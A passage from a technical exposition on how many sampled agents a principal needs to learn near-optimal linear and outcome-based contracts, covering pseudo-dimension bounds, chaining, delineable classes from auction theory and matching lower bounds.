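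Chaining avoids that factor by using several scales. It starts with one crude approximation to every list, then adds corrections from finer and finer sets, halving the scale each time. With each halving, the number of possible corrections grows only by a factor that depends on the pseudo-dimension. The corrections also halve in size, which multiplies the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality by four. Large errors in the fine corrections are therefore so unlikely that no extra samples are needed to cover the whole class at the finest scale.

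The bound from Li and colleagues has no factor of ln(1/ε), and they prove that it is within a constant factor of the best possible. Removing logarithmic factors can make a practical difference. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, used chaining to remove a factor of ln²(1/ε), which is about 9 at ε = 0.05, from a similar bound based on a variant of the pseudo-dimension that ignores very small differences in value.

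### Auctions learned from samples

The theorem reduces the statistical problem to finding a pseudo-dimension, and much of the method for finding it comes from research on auctions. A seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values can try to compute the auction with the highest expected revenue, but in practice she is more likely to have records of past buyers. Dütting and colleagues credit a 2014 paper by Cole and Roughgarden on revenue maximisation with starting work on learning from such samples. Balcan and her co-authors trace the use of samples back to 2004 and 2005, when Likhodedov and Sandholm presented algorithms that searched for auctions with high revenue on a sample but gave no guarantees about revenue from new buyers.

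Morgenstern and Roughgarden introduced the pseudo-dimension to the subject with *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions* (2015). A year later they studied sales of several items and, according to *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016), showed that some simple formats need few samples. These include second-price auctions with a reserve price for each item and sales in which buyers arrive one at a time and face posted prices.

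A seller's profit jumps much as a principal's does, because a small price increase can make a buyer decide not to buy. Balcan and colleagues found that, for many pricing rules and auctions, the profit from a fixed buyer is linear in the parameters except where the buyer's decision changes.

They illustrate this with a two-part tariff, where the buyer pays an entry fee and then a price per unit, as with a coffee machine and its pods. Their buyer values one unit at $6, two at $9, three at $11 and four at $12. With an entry fee of $1 and a unit price just under $3, she buys two units and pays almost $7. If the unit price is just over $3, the second unit is no longer worth its price, so she buys one and pays about $4. Between the prices at which she changes how many units she buys, her payment is the fee plus the unit price times a fixed number of units.

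If a buyer can buy at most four units, she has five choices, including buying nothing. For each pair of choices, she is indifferent between the two along a line in the plane of fees and unit prices. These ten lines divide the plane into regions, and the seller's revenue is linear within each region.

The general definition replaces the lines with hyperplanes, which are points for one parameter, lines for two, and planes for three. A class is (d, k)-delineable if its parameters are points in d-dimensional space and, for every input, k hyperplanes cut that space into pieces on which the value is linear. The two-part tariff for up to four units is (2, 10)-delineable. A single posted price is (1, 1)-delineable, because the only cut is at the buyer's valuation.

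### Counting the pieces

Balcan and colleagues prove that a (d, k)-delineable class has a pseudo-dimension of O(d log(dk)). They compare the number of patterns with the number of regions of parameter space that could produce a pattern, using the fact that M hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most (M + 1)ᵈ pieces.

Suppose that the class shatters s inputs, with thresholds τ₁, …, τ_s.

1. Each input has k hyperplanes. Drawing them all in the same space gives sk hyperplanes and at most (sk + 1)ᵈ pieces. Within each piece, the values of all s inputs are linear in the parameters.
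2. Within one piece, the parameters that reach a given input's threshold are separated from those that do not by a single extra hyperplane, because the value is linear there. The s inputs add s hyperplanes, which cut the piece into at most (s + 1)ᵈ smaller ones.
3. All parameters in one of these smaller pieces produce the same pattern. Shattering takes 2ˢ patterns, so there must be at least 2ˢ smaller pieces.

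Putting the counts together gives

2ˢ ≤ (sk + 1)ᵈ × (s + 1)ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially in s and the right side only like a power of s, so s cannot be large. Taking logarithms leads to the bound O(d log(dk)). (Parameters exactly on a hyperplane form extra pieces. If the value is linear on those too, as it is with these tariffs, counting them changes only the constants.)

For the tariff with up to four units, the inequality fails once s reaches 26, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 25. With up to a thousand units, there are 500,500 lines for each buyer, and the same calculation gives at most 61. The number of lines grows by a factor of about 50,000, but the bound less than triples. Adding parameters raises the bound more, since d multiplies the logarithm.

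The seven patterns in the example with posted prices came from a sharper version of this count. Balcan and colleagues point out that Morgenstern and Roughgarden's proofs for simple auctions also fit the scheme, but with pieces that are always rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Allowing hyperplanes at any angle extended the method to two-part tariffs, lotteries and other rules that nobody had analysed in this way. It also improved some existing bounds, such as the one for n buyers who each want only one of m items and face personal prices. There, the required sample fell from the order of nm² log n to nm log(nm).

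Dütting and colleagues apply the same theorem to contracts. There the parameters are the payments, and the cuts are where an agent switches from one action to another.

### A recent use: tuning algorithms

Many algorithms have settings that someone must choose before running them, and the best choice depends on the kind of problem. If past and future problem instances come from the same distribution, choosing the settings is another case of the general problem. The input is a problem instance, the parameter is a vector of settings, and the value is how well the algorithm does. In the simplest case there is one setting, and performance on each instance stays constant as the setting varies, except for a limited number of jumps. The pseudo-dimension is then at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of constant pieces, a fact that *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate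 Schedules* (2025) uses.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, study tuning several settings at once. One of their examples is the weighted group lasso, a form of regression whose d coefficients fall into p groups. The settings are p penalty weights, one for each group, and a larger weight pushes that group's coefficients towards zero. For each dataset, the algorithm fits the coefficients on one part of the data, and the loss is the prediction error on the other part.

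Changing a weight changes the fitted coefficients in a complicated way, so this loss is not piecewise linear. But whether the loss reaches a given threshold can be written as a logical statement about polynomials in the weights and the coefficients. Nguyen and Nguyen eliminate the coefficients, which leaves polynomials in the weights alone. The surfaces where these polynomials equal zero divide the space of weights into cells, as the hyperplanes did before. Whether the loss reaches the threshold is constant within each cell, and shattering s datasets takes at least 2ˢ cells. Elimination can produce a huge number of surfaces, but only the logarithm of that number enters the bound.

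The resulting pseudo-dimension is O(p(d + p)² log p), compared with O(p³d + p²d²) in earlier work. With 10 groups and 50 coefficients, and assuming for illustration that the hidden constants are 1 and losses never exceed 1, the pseudo-dimension bound is about 83,000. At ε = 0.05, the sample bound is still about 33 million, and each sample is an entire dataset. It is unclear how many of these samples are really needed, since the lower bounds that Nguyen and Nguyen prove are for a simpler case, in which the algorithm is judged by the same objective that it minimises when fitting.

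## How many sampled agents does a linear contract need?

A linear contract has only one parameter, the share α, but a small change in α can make many agents switch action at once. Counting the intervals of α between those switches, as Balcan and her co-authors did for auctions, gives a sample size that grows slowly with the number of actions. But the sample size need not grow with the number of actions at all, because a higher share never makes an agent choose an action with a lower expected reward.

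Every reward here lies between 0 and 1, as in the sample bounds of Dütting and colleagues, so a loss of 0.05 is 5% of the largest possible reward.

### Rewards rise in steps

Suppose that an agent takes an action with expected reward R and cost c when the share is α, and an action with expected reward R′ and cost c′ when the share is some higher α′. At each share, the action he takes is at least as good for him as the other one, so

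α′R′ − c′ ≥ α′R − c and αR − c ≥ αR′ − c′.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (α′ − α)(R′ − R) ≥ 0. Since α′ is larger than α, R′ is at least as large as R.

The agent's utility from each action is a straight line in α, with the action's expected reward as its slope and minus the action's cost as its intercept. The agent always takes the action whose line is highest, and as α rises, only a steeper line can overtake the current one. With n actions, this can happen at most n − 1 times. The expected reward the agent generates for the principal is therefore a non-decreasing step function of α, with at most n − 1 jumps, and the values of α where it jumps are the agent's critical values.

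Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur (2023), in *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes*, plot an example with four actions, where success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth 0:

| Cost of the action | Chance of success | Shares at which the agent takes it | Principal's utility at the lowest such share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | below 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 up to 0.5 | 0.15 |
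| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 up to 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.75 and above | 0.15 |

The principal keeps 1 − α of the reward. As α rises from one critical value to the next, the reward stays the same but her part of it shrinks, so the best α in each interval is the lowest one. For this agent, the best α overall is 0.5.

The average reward over a whole sample is also a step function, which can jump only where some sampled agent has a critical value. By the same reasoning, the principal can always find an empirical maximiser by checking 0 and the critical values of the agents in her sample. With 100 agents who have four actions each, she checks at most 301 shares, although the class contains infinitely many.

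### The number of actions enters through its logarithm

To bound the pseudo-dimension, we fix one agent and a threshold τ and count how often the principal's earnings from him cross τ as his share α rises from 0 to 1. Her earnings can go from below τ to at least τ only at a critical value, and there are at most n − 1 of these. They fall steadily along each of the n steps, so they can drop below τ at most once per step. That makes at most 2n − 1 crossings.

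With s agents there are at most s(2n − 1) changes in total, and so at most s(2n − 1) + 1 different patterns of answers. Shattering s agents takes 2ˢ patterns, so

2ˢ ≤ s(2n − 1) + 1.

With 100 actions this fails once s reaches 12, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 11. With a million actions it is at most 25. In general it is O(log n), which Dütting and colleagues derive from the theorem on delineable classes. Together with the general sample bound, this makes the class of linear contracts (ε, δ, N)-uniformly learnable for

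N = O((log n + log(1/δ)) / ε²).

The pseudo-dimension really does grow like log n. Dütting and colleagues prove this by numbering the actions and writing the numbers in binary, with one agent for each binary digit. A simplified version with n = 4 needs two agents. Each has a free action with expected reward 0.3. The first agent's reward rises to 0.5 at α = 0.4 and to 0.6 at α = 0.5. The second agent's reward rises to 0.4 at α = 0.25 and to 0.6 at α = 0.5. (Suitable costs produce any such staircase: each new action costs the previous one's cost plus the critical value times the increase in reward.) The principal then earns:

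| Share α | Binary number | From the first agent | From the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 01 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 00 | 0 | 0 |

With both thresholds at 0.30, the four shares produce all four patterns, and each pattern matches the binary number in its row. Where an agent's digit is 1, his reward has just risen enough to bring the principal's earnings back to 0.30. Where it is 0, his share has gone up but the reward hasn't changed, so she earns less.

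For larger n, we can number n − 1 shares in the same way and use log₂ n agents, one per digit. But because the shares all lie between 0 and 1, many are close together, and many of the differences between "at least 0.30" and "less than 0.30" shrink to about 1/n. A difference of one in a million counts as much toward the pseudo-dimension as a difference of one half. A principal who is willing to lose 0.05 doesn't need to distinguish such small differences, which suggests that she may not need log n at all.

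### Rounding a share up is cheap

She can remove n from the bound by considering only the multiples of some small step ε, together with α = 1. This is safe as long as she rounds shares up, because rounding down can take a share below a critical value. With a population of type B agents, α = 0.501 earns her 0.2495, almost the best possible 0.25, while α = 0.499 earns her nothing.

To see this in general, let α\* be the best share for a population D and let α̂ be the next share on the grid, at most ε higher. Write r(D, α) for the expected reward in the population. No agent produces less at α̂ than at α\*, so

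(1 − α̂) r(D, α̂) ≥ (1 − α\* − ε) r(D, α\*) ≥ OPT − ε.

The last step holds because r(D, α\*) is at most 1. The grid's representation error is therefore at most ε for every distribution, no matter how many critical values the agents have or where they lie.

The grid contains about 1/ε contracts, so its pseudo-dimension is at most about log₂(1/ε). Splitting the allowed loss between rounding and sampling then gives the bound of Dütting and colleagues,

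N = O((log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²).

When agents have more than about 1/ε actions, this bound is better than the one with log n. The principal also doesn't need to know how many actions the agents have, and her computation is simple because she compares only about 1/ε sample averages.

Choosing the finite set of shares more cleverly would not help much. Dütting and colleagues prove that any subclass of linear contracts with representation error at most ε has a pseudo-dimension of at least a constant times the smaller of log(1/ε) and log n. An argument based on pseudo-dimension alone therefore cannot avoid one of these logarithms. The grid bound also guarantees accurate averages only for shares on the grid. Høgsgaard notes that, for large n, this left a gap between the known results for finding one good contract and those for estimating all of them.

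### Agents who choose sets of tasks

The number of actions n can be very large when an agent chooses a set of tasks. A musician might decide separately whether to record a video, go on tour or hire a producer, and T such tasks give 2ᵀ possible sets. If we treat each set as one action, the O(log n) bound on the pseudo-dimension becomes O(T). But the proof depends only on the number of critical values, so if no agent has more than K of them, the pseudo-dimension is O(log K). For some kinds of work, K is far below 2ᵀ.

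One such case is work in which tasks support each other. Buying a computer, for example, can make several other tasks more productive. Suppose the reward function is supermodular and the cost function is submodular, meaning that each task adds at least as much reward, and at most as much cost, when the agent already does more of the others. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur prove that there are then at most T critical values.

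*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) proves in a few lines that the agent never drops a task as his share rises. Suppose he did drop some tasks when his share went from low to high. At the low share, those tasks were worth adding to the tasks he does at both shares. At the high share he still does those common tasks, and perhaps others, so the dropped tasks would add at least as much reward at no greater cost, and he would keep more of that reward. Adding them back would leave him no worse off, and because ties go to the choice the principal prefers, he would already be doing them. His set of tasks can therefore only grow as his share rises, and with T tasks available it can grow at most T times.

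*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* cites this result but reverses the conditions, giving them as a submodular reward and a supermodular cost. The four-action example above refutes the reversed version. Its actions are doing neither of two tasks, only the first, only the second, or both. The rewards add up, so the reward is submodular. Doing both tasks costs 0.30, more than the sum of their separate costs, 0.05 and 0.15, so the cost is supermodular. The reversed version would therefore allow at most two critical values, but there are three. The number can be much larger, since Feldman describes a submodular reward function for which, even with additive costs, the agent chooses each of the 2ᵀ − 1 non-empty sets of tasks at some share.

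Between these extremes are rewards with the gross substitutes property, which comes from the study of markets. Under this property, when some tasks become more expensive, the agent has no reason to drop a task whose cost has not changed. In Feldman's example with three tasks, the agent first does task 1 alone, then swaps it for task 2, then resumes task 1 alongside task 2, and finally adds task 3. The agent has four critical values, more than the number of tasks, so the argument about growing sets fails.

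The replacement argument ranks the tasks from 1 (cheapest) to T (most expensive) and adds up the ranks of the tasks the agent does. With gross substitutes and additive costs, every switch either adds a task or replaces one with a more expensive one, so the total rises by at least 1 each time. In the example, it goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and then 6. The total cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + T, so there are at most T(T + 1)/2 critical values. *Combinatorial Contracts* (2021) first proved a bound of this order, and also found that checking every critical value is impractical for submodular rewards in general.

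For an agent with 20 tasks, the counting inequality gives these bounds:

| Kind of work | Most critical values | Pseudo-dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,048,575 | 25 |
| Gross substitutes, additive costs | 210 | 12 |
| Tasks that support each other | 20 | 8 |

The best share is also easier to compute when agents have few critical values. If the principal can work out an agent's best response to any share, she can find his critical values without listing all his sets of tasks. She starts with his choices at α = 0 and α = 1. If they differ, she computes the share at which he would be indifferent between them and finds his choice there. She then repeats this on each side of that share until no new choices appear.

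In the four-action example, the first such share is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. The agent prefers the second task alone at that share, so the procedure searches both halves and finds the critical values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur trace this procedure to earlier work on how the solutions of optimisation problems change with their inputs. The procedure's running time is proportional to the number of critical values.

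### All shares at once, whatever the number of actions

Høgsgaard proved that the number of critical values has no effect on the sample size needed for linear contracts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample averages of all linear contracts are within ε of their expected values if

N ≥ 3,456 ln(4/δ) / ε².

This contains neither n nor log(1/ε). Up to the constant, it is also what Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single contract fixed in advance.

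The proof covers the class with a finite set of contracts, as in the chaining argument for general classes, but chooses the set to suit linear contracts. A grid over α is not enough. If all agents have a critical value just above a grid point, two almost equal shares on either side of that value can have completely different utilities. Rounding up protects the principal from a large loss at the best share, but it does not make the utilities of neighboring shares similar, which accuracy at every share roughly requires.

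For a given sample, Høgsgaard therefore also divides the range of the average reward, as a function of α, into bands of height ν. The average reward never falls as α increases, so the shares that put it in a particular band form an interval. The cover consists of one share from each of these intervals, together with a grid over α with step ν. The bands separate the shares on either side of a jump in the reward, and the grid provides enough shares where the reward is flat.

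Any share α has a representative α̂ in the cover that differs from it by at most ν and whose average reward lies in the same band. All agents' rewards move in the same direction as α, so the average size of the individual changes equals the change in the average, which is at most ν. Without this property, one agent's reward could rise by a half while another's fell by a half, leaving the average unchanged. The principal's share of the reward also changes by at most ν, so her utility at α and at α̂ differs by at most 2ν, averaged over the agents.

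The cover has at most 6/ν shares, whatever the sample size and the number of actions. A finer cover has more shares, but the chaining argument uses only the square root of the logarithm of that number at each scale, and the total over all scales is finite. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most 6√6/√N, or about 14.7/√N, and no factor of log(1/ε) remains.

This bounds the average of the largest error over samples. The largest error in a particular sample could still be higher, so the last step uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity is far from its mean when no single observation affects it much. Replacing one agent in the sample changes each average by at most 1/N, so the largest error is very unlikely to be much above its mean.

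Feldman's survey describes the number of critical values for agents with many tasks as governing both the time needed to compute a contract and the number of samples needed to learn one. Høgsgaard's theorem shows that for linear contracts, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of critical values, which then matters only for computation time. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur study agents who match resources to tasks, where the best response to a given share is easy to compute but the number of critical values can grow faster than any polynomial, so listing them all may be impractical. A principal who wants to be within ε of the best share can still use a grid and compute each agent's best response at only about 1/ε shares.

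Other cases remain hard to compute no matter how much data is available. Feldman reports that for submodular rewards, finding the best share for a single known agent is NP-hard if the algorithm can only look up the reward of a given set of tasks.

### A shorter derivation

We can also reach the same rate by estimating rewards first and then utilities. Let r(θ, α) be the expected reward from type θ at share α. We consider the class of these reward functions, ignoring the principal's payment.

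This class has a pseudo-dimension of at most 1. An agent's reward never falls as his share rises, so it stays at or above any threshold it reaches. Given any two agents and a threshold for each, the agent who needs the lower share to reach his threshold has therefore reached it whenever the other has reached his. The patterns "only the first" and "only the second" cannot both occur, so no pair of agents is shattered.

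The general bound, with a pseudo-dimension of 1 and values of at most 1, gives accurate average rewards at all shares for N = O((1 + ln(1/δ))/ε²). The principal's utility from an agent is (1 − α) r(θ, α), and the factor 1 − α is the same for every agent. It therefore comes out of both the sample average and the expectation:

|u(S, α) − u(D, α)| = (1 − α) × |r(S, α) − r(D, α)| ≤ |r(S, α) − r(D, α)|.

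So if the average reward is accurate to within ε at every share, the average utility is too.

This is consistent with the pseudo-dimension of order log n for utilities. The utility (1 − α) r(θ, α) reaches τ exactly when the reward r(θ, α) reaches τ/(1 − α), a threshold that rises with α. As α increases, the threshold can overtake an agent's reward, the reward can jump above it at the agent's next critical value, and the threshold can overtake it again, as in the binary example. The extra patterns come entirely from the factor 1 − α, which the principal knows and does not need to estimate.

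This version hides its constant inside the general theorem, but a classical result gives an explicit one. Draw N independent numbers from any distribution, and for each x compare the fraction of the sample at or below x with the true probability. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that the largest of these differences, over all x, exceeds t with probability at most

2 exp(−2Nt²).

This is Hoeffding's bound for one value of x, yet it holds for every x at once.

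To apply the inequality, we choose a reward level y between 0 and 1 and record the lowest share at which each agent's expected reward reaches y. The fraction of sampled agents who produce at least y at share α is the fraction whose recorded share is at most α. Integrating the inequality over t shows that the largest error in this fraction, over all α, has a mean of at most √(π/(2N)).

An agent's expected reward equals the length of the range of levels he reaches, so averaging the fractions over all levels y gives the average reward. The largest error in this average also has a mean of at most √(π/(2N)). By McDiarmid's inequality, the largest error exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the two terms are 1.253/√N and 1.224/√N, so the average utilities of all linear contracts are accurate to within 2.48/√N with probability at least 95%.

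### Two populations that are hard to tell apart

Dütting and colleagues prove that the rate ln(1/δ)/ε² cannot be improved, using two populations made up of the earlier types A and B. Only type B needs a share of at least 1/2 to work. Type A makes up 1/2 − 4ε of the first population and 1/2 + 4ε of the second.

In the first population, the principal's best choice is α = 1/2, which earns 1/4. Any share below 1/2 earns at most 1/4 − 2ε. In the second, the best choice is α = 0, which earns 1/4 + 2ε, while any share of 1/2 or more earns at most 1/4. A contract within ε of the best must therefore have α of at least 1/2 in the first population and below 1/2 in the second. Anyone who can reliably choose such a contract from a sample can use its α to tell which population the sample came from.

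That is the problem of deciding whether a coin lands heads slightly less or slightly more than half the time. Suppose that its bias is x in one direction or the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, is at most 16x² for a single toss, and it adds up over independent tosses. A standard inequality then implies that any rule based on N tosses errs for at least one of the two coins with probability at least

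(1/4) exp(−16x²N).

For this to be no more than δ, N must be at least ln(1/(4δ))/(16x²). Setting x = 4ε gives a lower bound proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² when δ is small.

The argument applies however the principal uses her data, not only when she uses the empirical maximiser. It needs only two types with two actions each, so before Høgsgaard's theorem it remained possible that larger sets of actions made it harder to estimate all the averages accurately.

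### Constants and growth rates

In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Høgsgaard calls it optimal to pick the percentage that performed best in past samples. "Optimal" here refers to how the sample size grows as ε and δ shrink, and leaves the constants open. They matter a great deal to anyone planning a pilot. For a final loss of at most 0.05 with probability at least 95%, the arguments above give:

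| Argument | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Sufficient: Høgsgaard's constants | about 24 million |
| Sufficient: grid of step 0.025 and union bound | 23,688 |
| Sufficient: reward levels, as in the shorter derivation | 9,819 |
| Necessary for some populations: lower bound of Dütting and colleagues | 3 |

The first and third figures require averages accurate to 0.025, because the empirical maximiser can fall short of the best contract by twice the error in the averages. Halving the error multiplies the constant in Høgsgaard's theorem by four, from 3,456 to 13,824. (The corollary about choosing a contract states a constant of 6,912, but its proof uses 13,824.) Høgsgaard did not try to make the constants small, so the figure of 24 million is mostly a result of choosing a convenient proof. The figure for the grid allows 0.025 for rounding and requires averages accurate to 0.0125 at 41 shares.

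The grid needs far fewer agents if the allowed loss is split differently between rounding and sampling error. With a step of 0.0025, rounding loses at most 0.0025, so the averages need to be accurate only to 0.02375. There are now 401 shares, but the increase barely affects the union bound, and 8,584 agents are enough. At this accuracy, the grid needs fewer agents than the calculation with reward levels, even though the grid's bound has an unnecessary factor of log(1/ε) and the other has the best possible rate. The order reverses for stricter targets. For a final loss of 0.01, a grid of step 0.0004 needs about 250,000 agents, and the calculation with reward levels needs about 245,000. The advantage of the better rate grows slowly as the allowed loss shrinks further.

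The lower bound of 3 is also loose. A bias slightly above 2ε already makes the wrong choice lose more than ε. With ε = 0.05, this means telling apart populations with just under 40% and just over 60% of type A. The best test picks the majority type in the sample, and it needs about 65 agents to err less than 5% of the time. So guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 for every population takes somewhere between about 65 and 8,584 agents.

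Even the upper end of that range is manageable for a large platform, but the loss is measured as a fraction of the largest possible reward. Suppose the most successful video could bring a platform $1 million and a typical one brings $1,000. A loss of 0.05 then means $50,000 per video, which is useless as a guarantee. To guarantee a loss of at most $100 per video, the platform would need ε = 0.0001, for which the calculation with reward levels gives about 2.5 billion samples. Real populations may need far fewer, but a bound that holds for every distribution must cover those in which rare, enormous successes determine the best share.

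## How many does a separate payment for each outcome need?

The salesperson's bonus for a big sale earned the principal $40 more than the best commission. To find such a bonus from a sample of agents, the principal has to choose m payments, one for each outcome, whereas a commission requires choosing only a single share. The number of agents she needs to sample grows roughly in proportion to m and at most logarithmically with the number of actions available to them. Finding the best contract for the sampled agents is much harder than collecting the sample.

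Rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but a payment in that range can be larger than the reward for the same outcome, so the principal's utility can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

### Each pair of actions gives a hyperplane

An agent is indifferent between actions a and b when

Σⱼ (fₐⱼ − f_bⱼ) tⱼ = cₐ − c_b.

For a given agent the probabilities and costs are fixed, so this is one linear equation in the m payments, and its solutions form a hyperplane. The salesperson's two effort levels are equally likely to produce a small sale, so the payment for a small sale cancels out of his equation. He is indifferent when the payment for a big sale exceeds the payment for no sale by $200. He works hard on the side of that plane where the difference is larger.

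An agent with n actions has at most n(n − 1)/2 such hyperplanes. In each region between them, he always chooses the same action, so the principal's utility from him is linear in the payments. It is also linear on each hyperplane. The agent is indifferent between two actions there, so the principal prefers the one with the higher reward net of cost, which is the same action everywhere on the hyperplane.

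This is the structure that Balcan and her co-authors called delineable, with m parameters and fewer than n² cuts per agent. From their theorem, Dütting and colleagues obtain a pseudo-dimension of

O(m log n + m log m),

with or without a cap on the payments. For agents with 10 actions and 5 outcomes, the counting inequality behind the theorem gives at most 92. Raising the number of actions to 1,000 takes this to 168, and doubling the number of outcomes instead takes it to 209.

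For bounded contracts, the general sample bound then makes all the averages accurate to within ε for

N = O((m log n + m log m + log(1/δ)) / ε²).

### A binary number in every payment

The pseudo-dimension can reach order m log n. With linear contracts, one share could encode a binary number, with each of log₂ n agents responding to one digit. With m outcomes, the principal can encode a separate number in the payment for each outcome that has a reward.

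The construction uses m − 1 groups of log₂ n agents, one group for each outcome other than nothing. An agent in group j produces either outcome j or nothing, so only the payments for those two outcomes affect him. If producing nothing pays zero, the principal can choose tⱼ, the payment for outcome j, to get any pattern in group j without affecting the other groups. The class therefore shatters all (m − 1) log₂ n agents. With 4 actions and 6 outcomes, there are 10 agents and 1,024 patterns.

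Dütting and colleagues show that the principal can't avoid much of this by searching a smaller class of contracts. They use a population of m equally common types. One type never produces anything, so any payment for producing nothing is wasted on him. Each of the others can produce one particular outcome j, at a cost aⱼ. The best contract pays each of them exactly his cost. If a payment is too high by more than x, the principal loses more than x/m, and if it is too low, she loses that agent's output.

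The costs aⱼ could be anything, so a class with a small representation error must contain a contract close to each point of an m-dimensional grid, and those contracts are enough for the binary construction. Any subclass with representation error ε has a pseudo-dimension of at least a constant times the smaller of m log n and m log(1/ε). The proof requires ε to be below 1/(24m²), which is 1/2,400 for ten outcomes. For larger values of ε, such as 0.05, the smallest possible pseudo-dimension isn't known.

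### Rounding with a small profit share

Rounding the share up removed n from the bound for linear contracts. This was safe because a higher share never makes an agent less productive. When each outcome has its own payment, neither rounding up nor rounding down is safe in this way.

Suppose that an agent can make a polished video, worth 1 to the platform, at a cost of 0.09, or a quick one, worth 0.2, at no cost. Under a contract that pays 0.40 for a polished video and 0.31 for a quick one, he makes the polished video and the platform earns 0.60. If the platform rounds both payments up to the next multiple of 0.1, both become 0.40, so he makes the quick video and the platform loses 0.20. Rounding down would not change his choice here, but it would cause the same loss under a contract that pays 0.49 and 0.40. Rounding to a finer grid would still make some agents switch, though not the same ones.

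Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, found that small changes to a contract t are safe if they move it towards the reward vector r = (r₁, …, r_m). Moving a fraction λ of the way gives the contract t + λ(r − t), which pays the agent as before plus a share λ of the principal's profit. If that extra share makes him switch action, the new action must be at least as profitable for her under the old contract. Moving a linear contract towards r means raising its share α, so rounding a share up is a special case.

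A profit share also protects against rounding errors, provided they are much smaller than λ. Start from the best contract t, add the profit share, and then round every payment down to a multiple of some small step η. Say that the agent took action a before and takes b now. Write Pₐ for the principal's expected profit from action a under the original contract t, and Dₐ for the average amount that rounding takes off the agent's pay under action a, which lies between 0 and η. Adding the two best-response inequalities cancels the costs, as it did for linear contracts, and leaves

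λ(P_b − Pₐ) ≥ D_b − Dₐ.

So P_b is at least Pₐ − η/λ. The principal now earns (1 − λ)P_b + D_b, and averaging over the population, her total loss is at most

λ + η/λ.

The first term is the cost of the profit share, and the second is the remaining loss from rounding. Setting λ = ε/2 and η = ε²/4 makes each term ε/2, so the total loss is at most ε. This bound holds for every distribution of types and any number of actions.

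Zhu and colleagues use a more elaborate set of contracts, describing each by its direction and distance from r. They choose enough directions that every possible contract lies within an angle of ε² of one of them, which is a covering problem from coding theory, and then place contracts at regular distances along each direction. The angle must be as small as ε² because a sideways error matters 1/λ times as much as a step towards r, and the steps are of size ε. The set contains about (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts. Nobody knows how to construct a set that small efficiently in high dimensions, and the best known methods give (1/ε)^(Cm) contracts for some constant C.

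Dütting and colleagues put the representation error of this set at no more than 20ε√m. After rescaling to bring the error down to ε, they get a pseudo-dimension of O(m log(1/ε) + m log m), and so a near-optimal bounded contract from

N = O((m log(1/ε) + m log m + log(1/δ)) / ε²)

agents. The number of actions has dropped out.

The calculation with the profit share also shows that an ordinary grid with step ε²/4 always contains a contract within ε of the best, because the contract constructed above is a point on that grid. Simple uniform grids can therefore work for contracts, although Zhu and colleagues write that they don't and rounding the best contract directly can fail. The grid has (1 + 4/ε²)^m points, so its pseudo-dimension is O(m log(1/ε)), and the term m log m is unnecessary.

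It also gives explicit sample sizes. With payments in multiples of one millionth and λ = 0.001, rounding loses at most 0.002. For a total loss of at most 0.05 with probability at least 95%, the averages on the grid must then be accurate to 0.024, and the union bound gives:

| Number of outcomes | Contracts on the grid | Agents that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 10¹⁸ | 156,721 |
| 10 | about 10⁶⁰ | 492,514 |
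| 100 | about 10⁶⁰⁰ | 4,809,862 |

For a linear contract, 8,584 agents were enough. The wider range of utilities accounts for a factor of four in the difference, because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the square of the range.

### One hidden coin per outcome

Every method needs a sample size at least proportional to m. To prove this, Dütting and colleagues make a copy of types A and B for each of the m − 1 outcomes with a reward. In copy j, success means producing outcome j, and as before, only the Bs need a payment of 1/2 to work for it. All the copies are equally common, but within each copy either the As or the Bs are slightly more numerous, with shares of 1/2 + 8ε and 1/2 − 8ε (58% and 42% for ε = 0.01).

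The right payment for outcome j is 0 if As are in the majority and 1/2 if Bs are. The wrong one costs the principal 4ε on the agents in that copy. Her overall loss is therefore 4ε times the fraction of payments she gets wrong, and to stay within ε she must get at least three quarters of them right. (The published proof puts the loss per wrong payment at 2ε or more, which by itself would let her get half of them wrong. The populations it defines do give the 4ε that the argument needs.)

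An agent from one copy carries no information about the coin in another. If calling one coin with any reliability takes C/ε² agents, for some constant C, then a sample of fewer than (m − 1)C/(30ε²) agents leaves at least 29 out of every 30 coins with too few. In the proof, any rule calls each of those coins wrong with probability at least 30/64, which is little better than guessing. It therefore gets at least 29/64 of all the coins wrong on average. A rule that gets at most a quarter of them wrong in at least three samples out of four would average no more than 28/64, so such a rule needs N to be at least of order m/ε².

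Linear contracts already required ln(1/δ)/ε² agents, and with two outcomes the best bounded contract is linear, so that requirement carries over. Together, the two arguments give a lower bound of order

(m + log(1/δ)) / ε².

### The remaining logarithm

The upper bound multiplies m by a logarithmic factor that the lower bound lacks. We can prove the upper bound using either the grid or the whole class, so this factor is at most of order log(1/ε) or log(mn), whichever is smaller. The gap may be an artifact of the proofs, or learning bounded contracts may really be that much harder than calling m coins.

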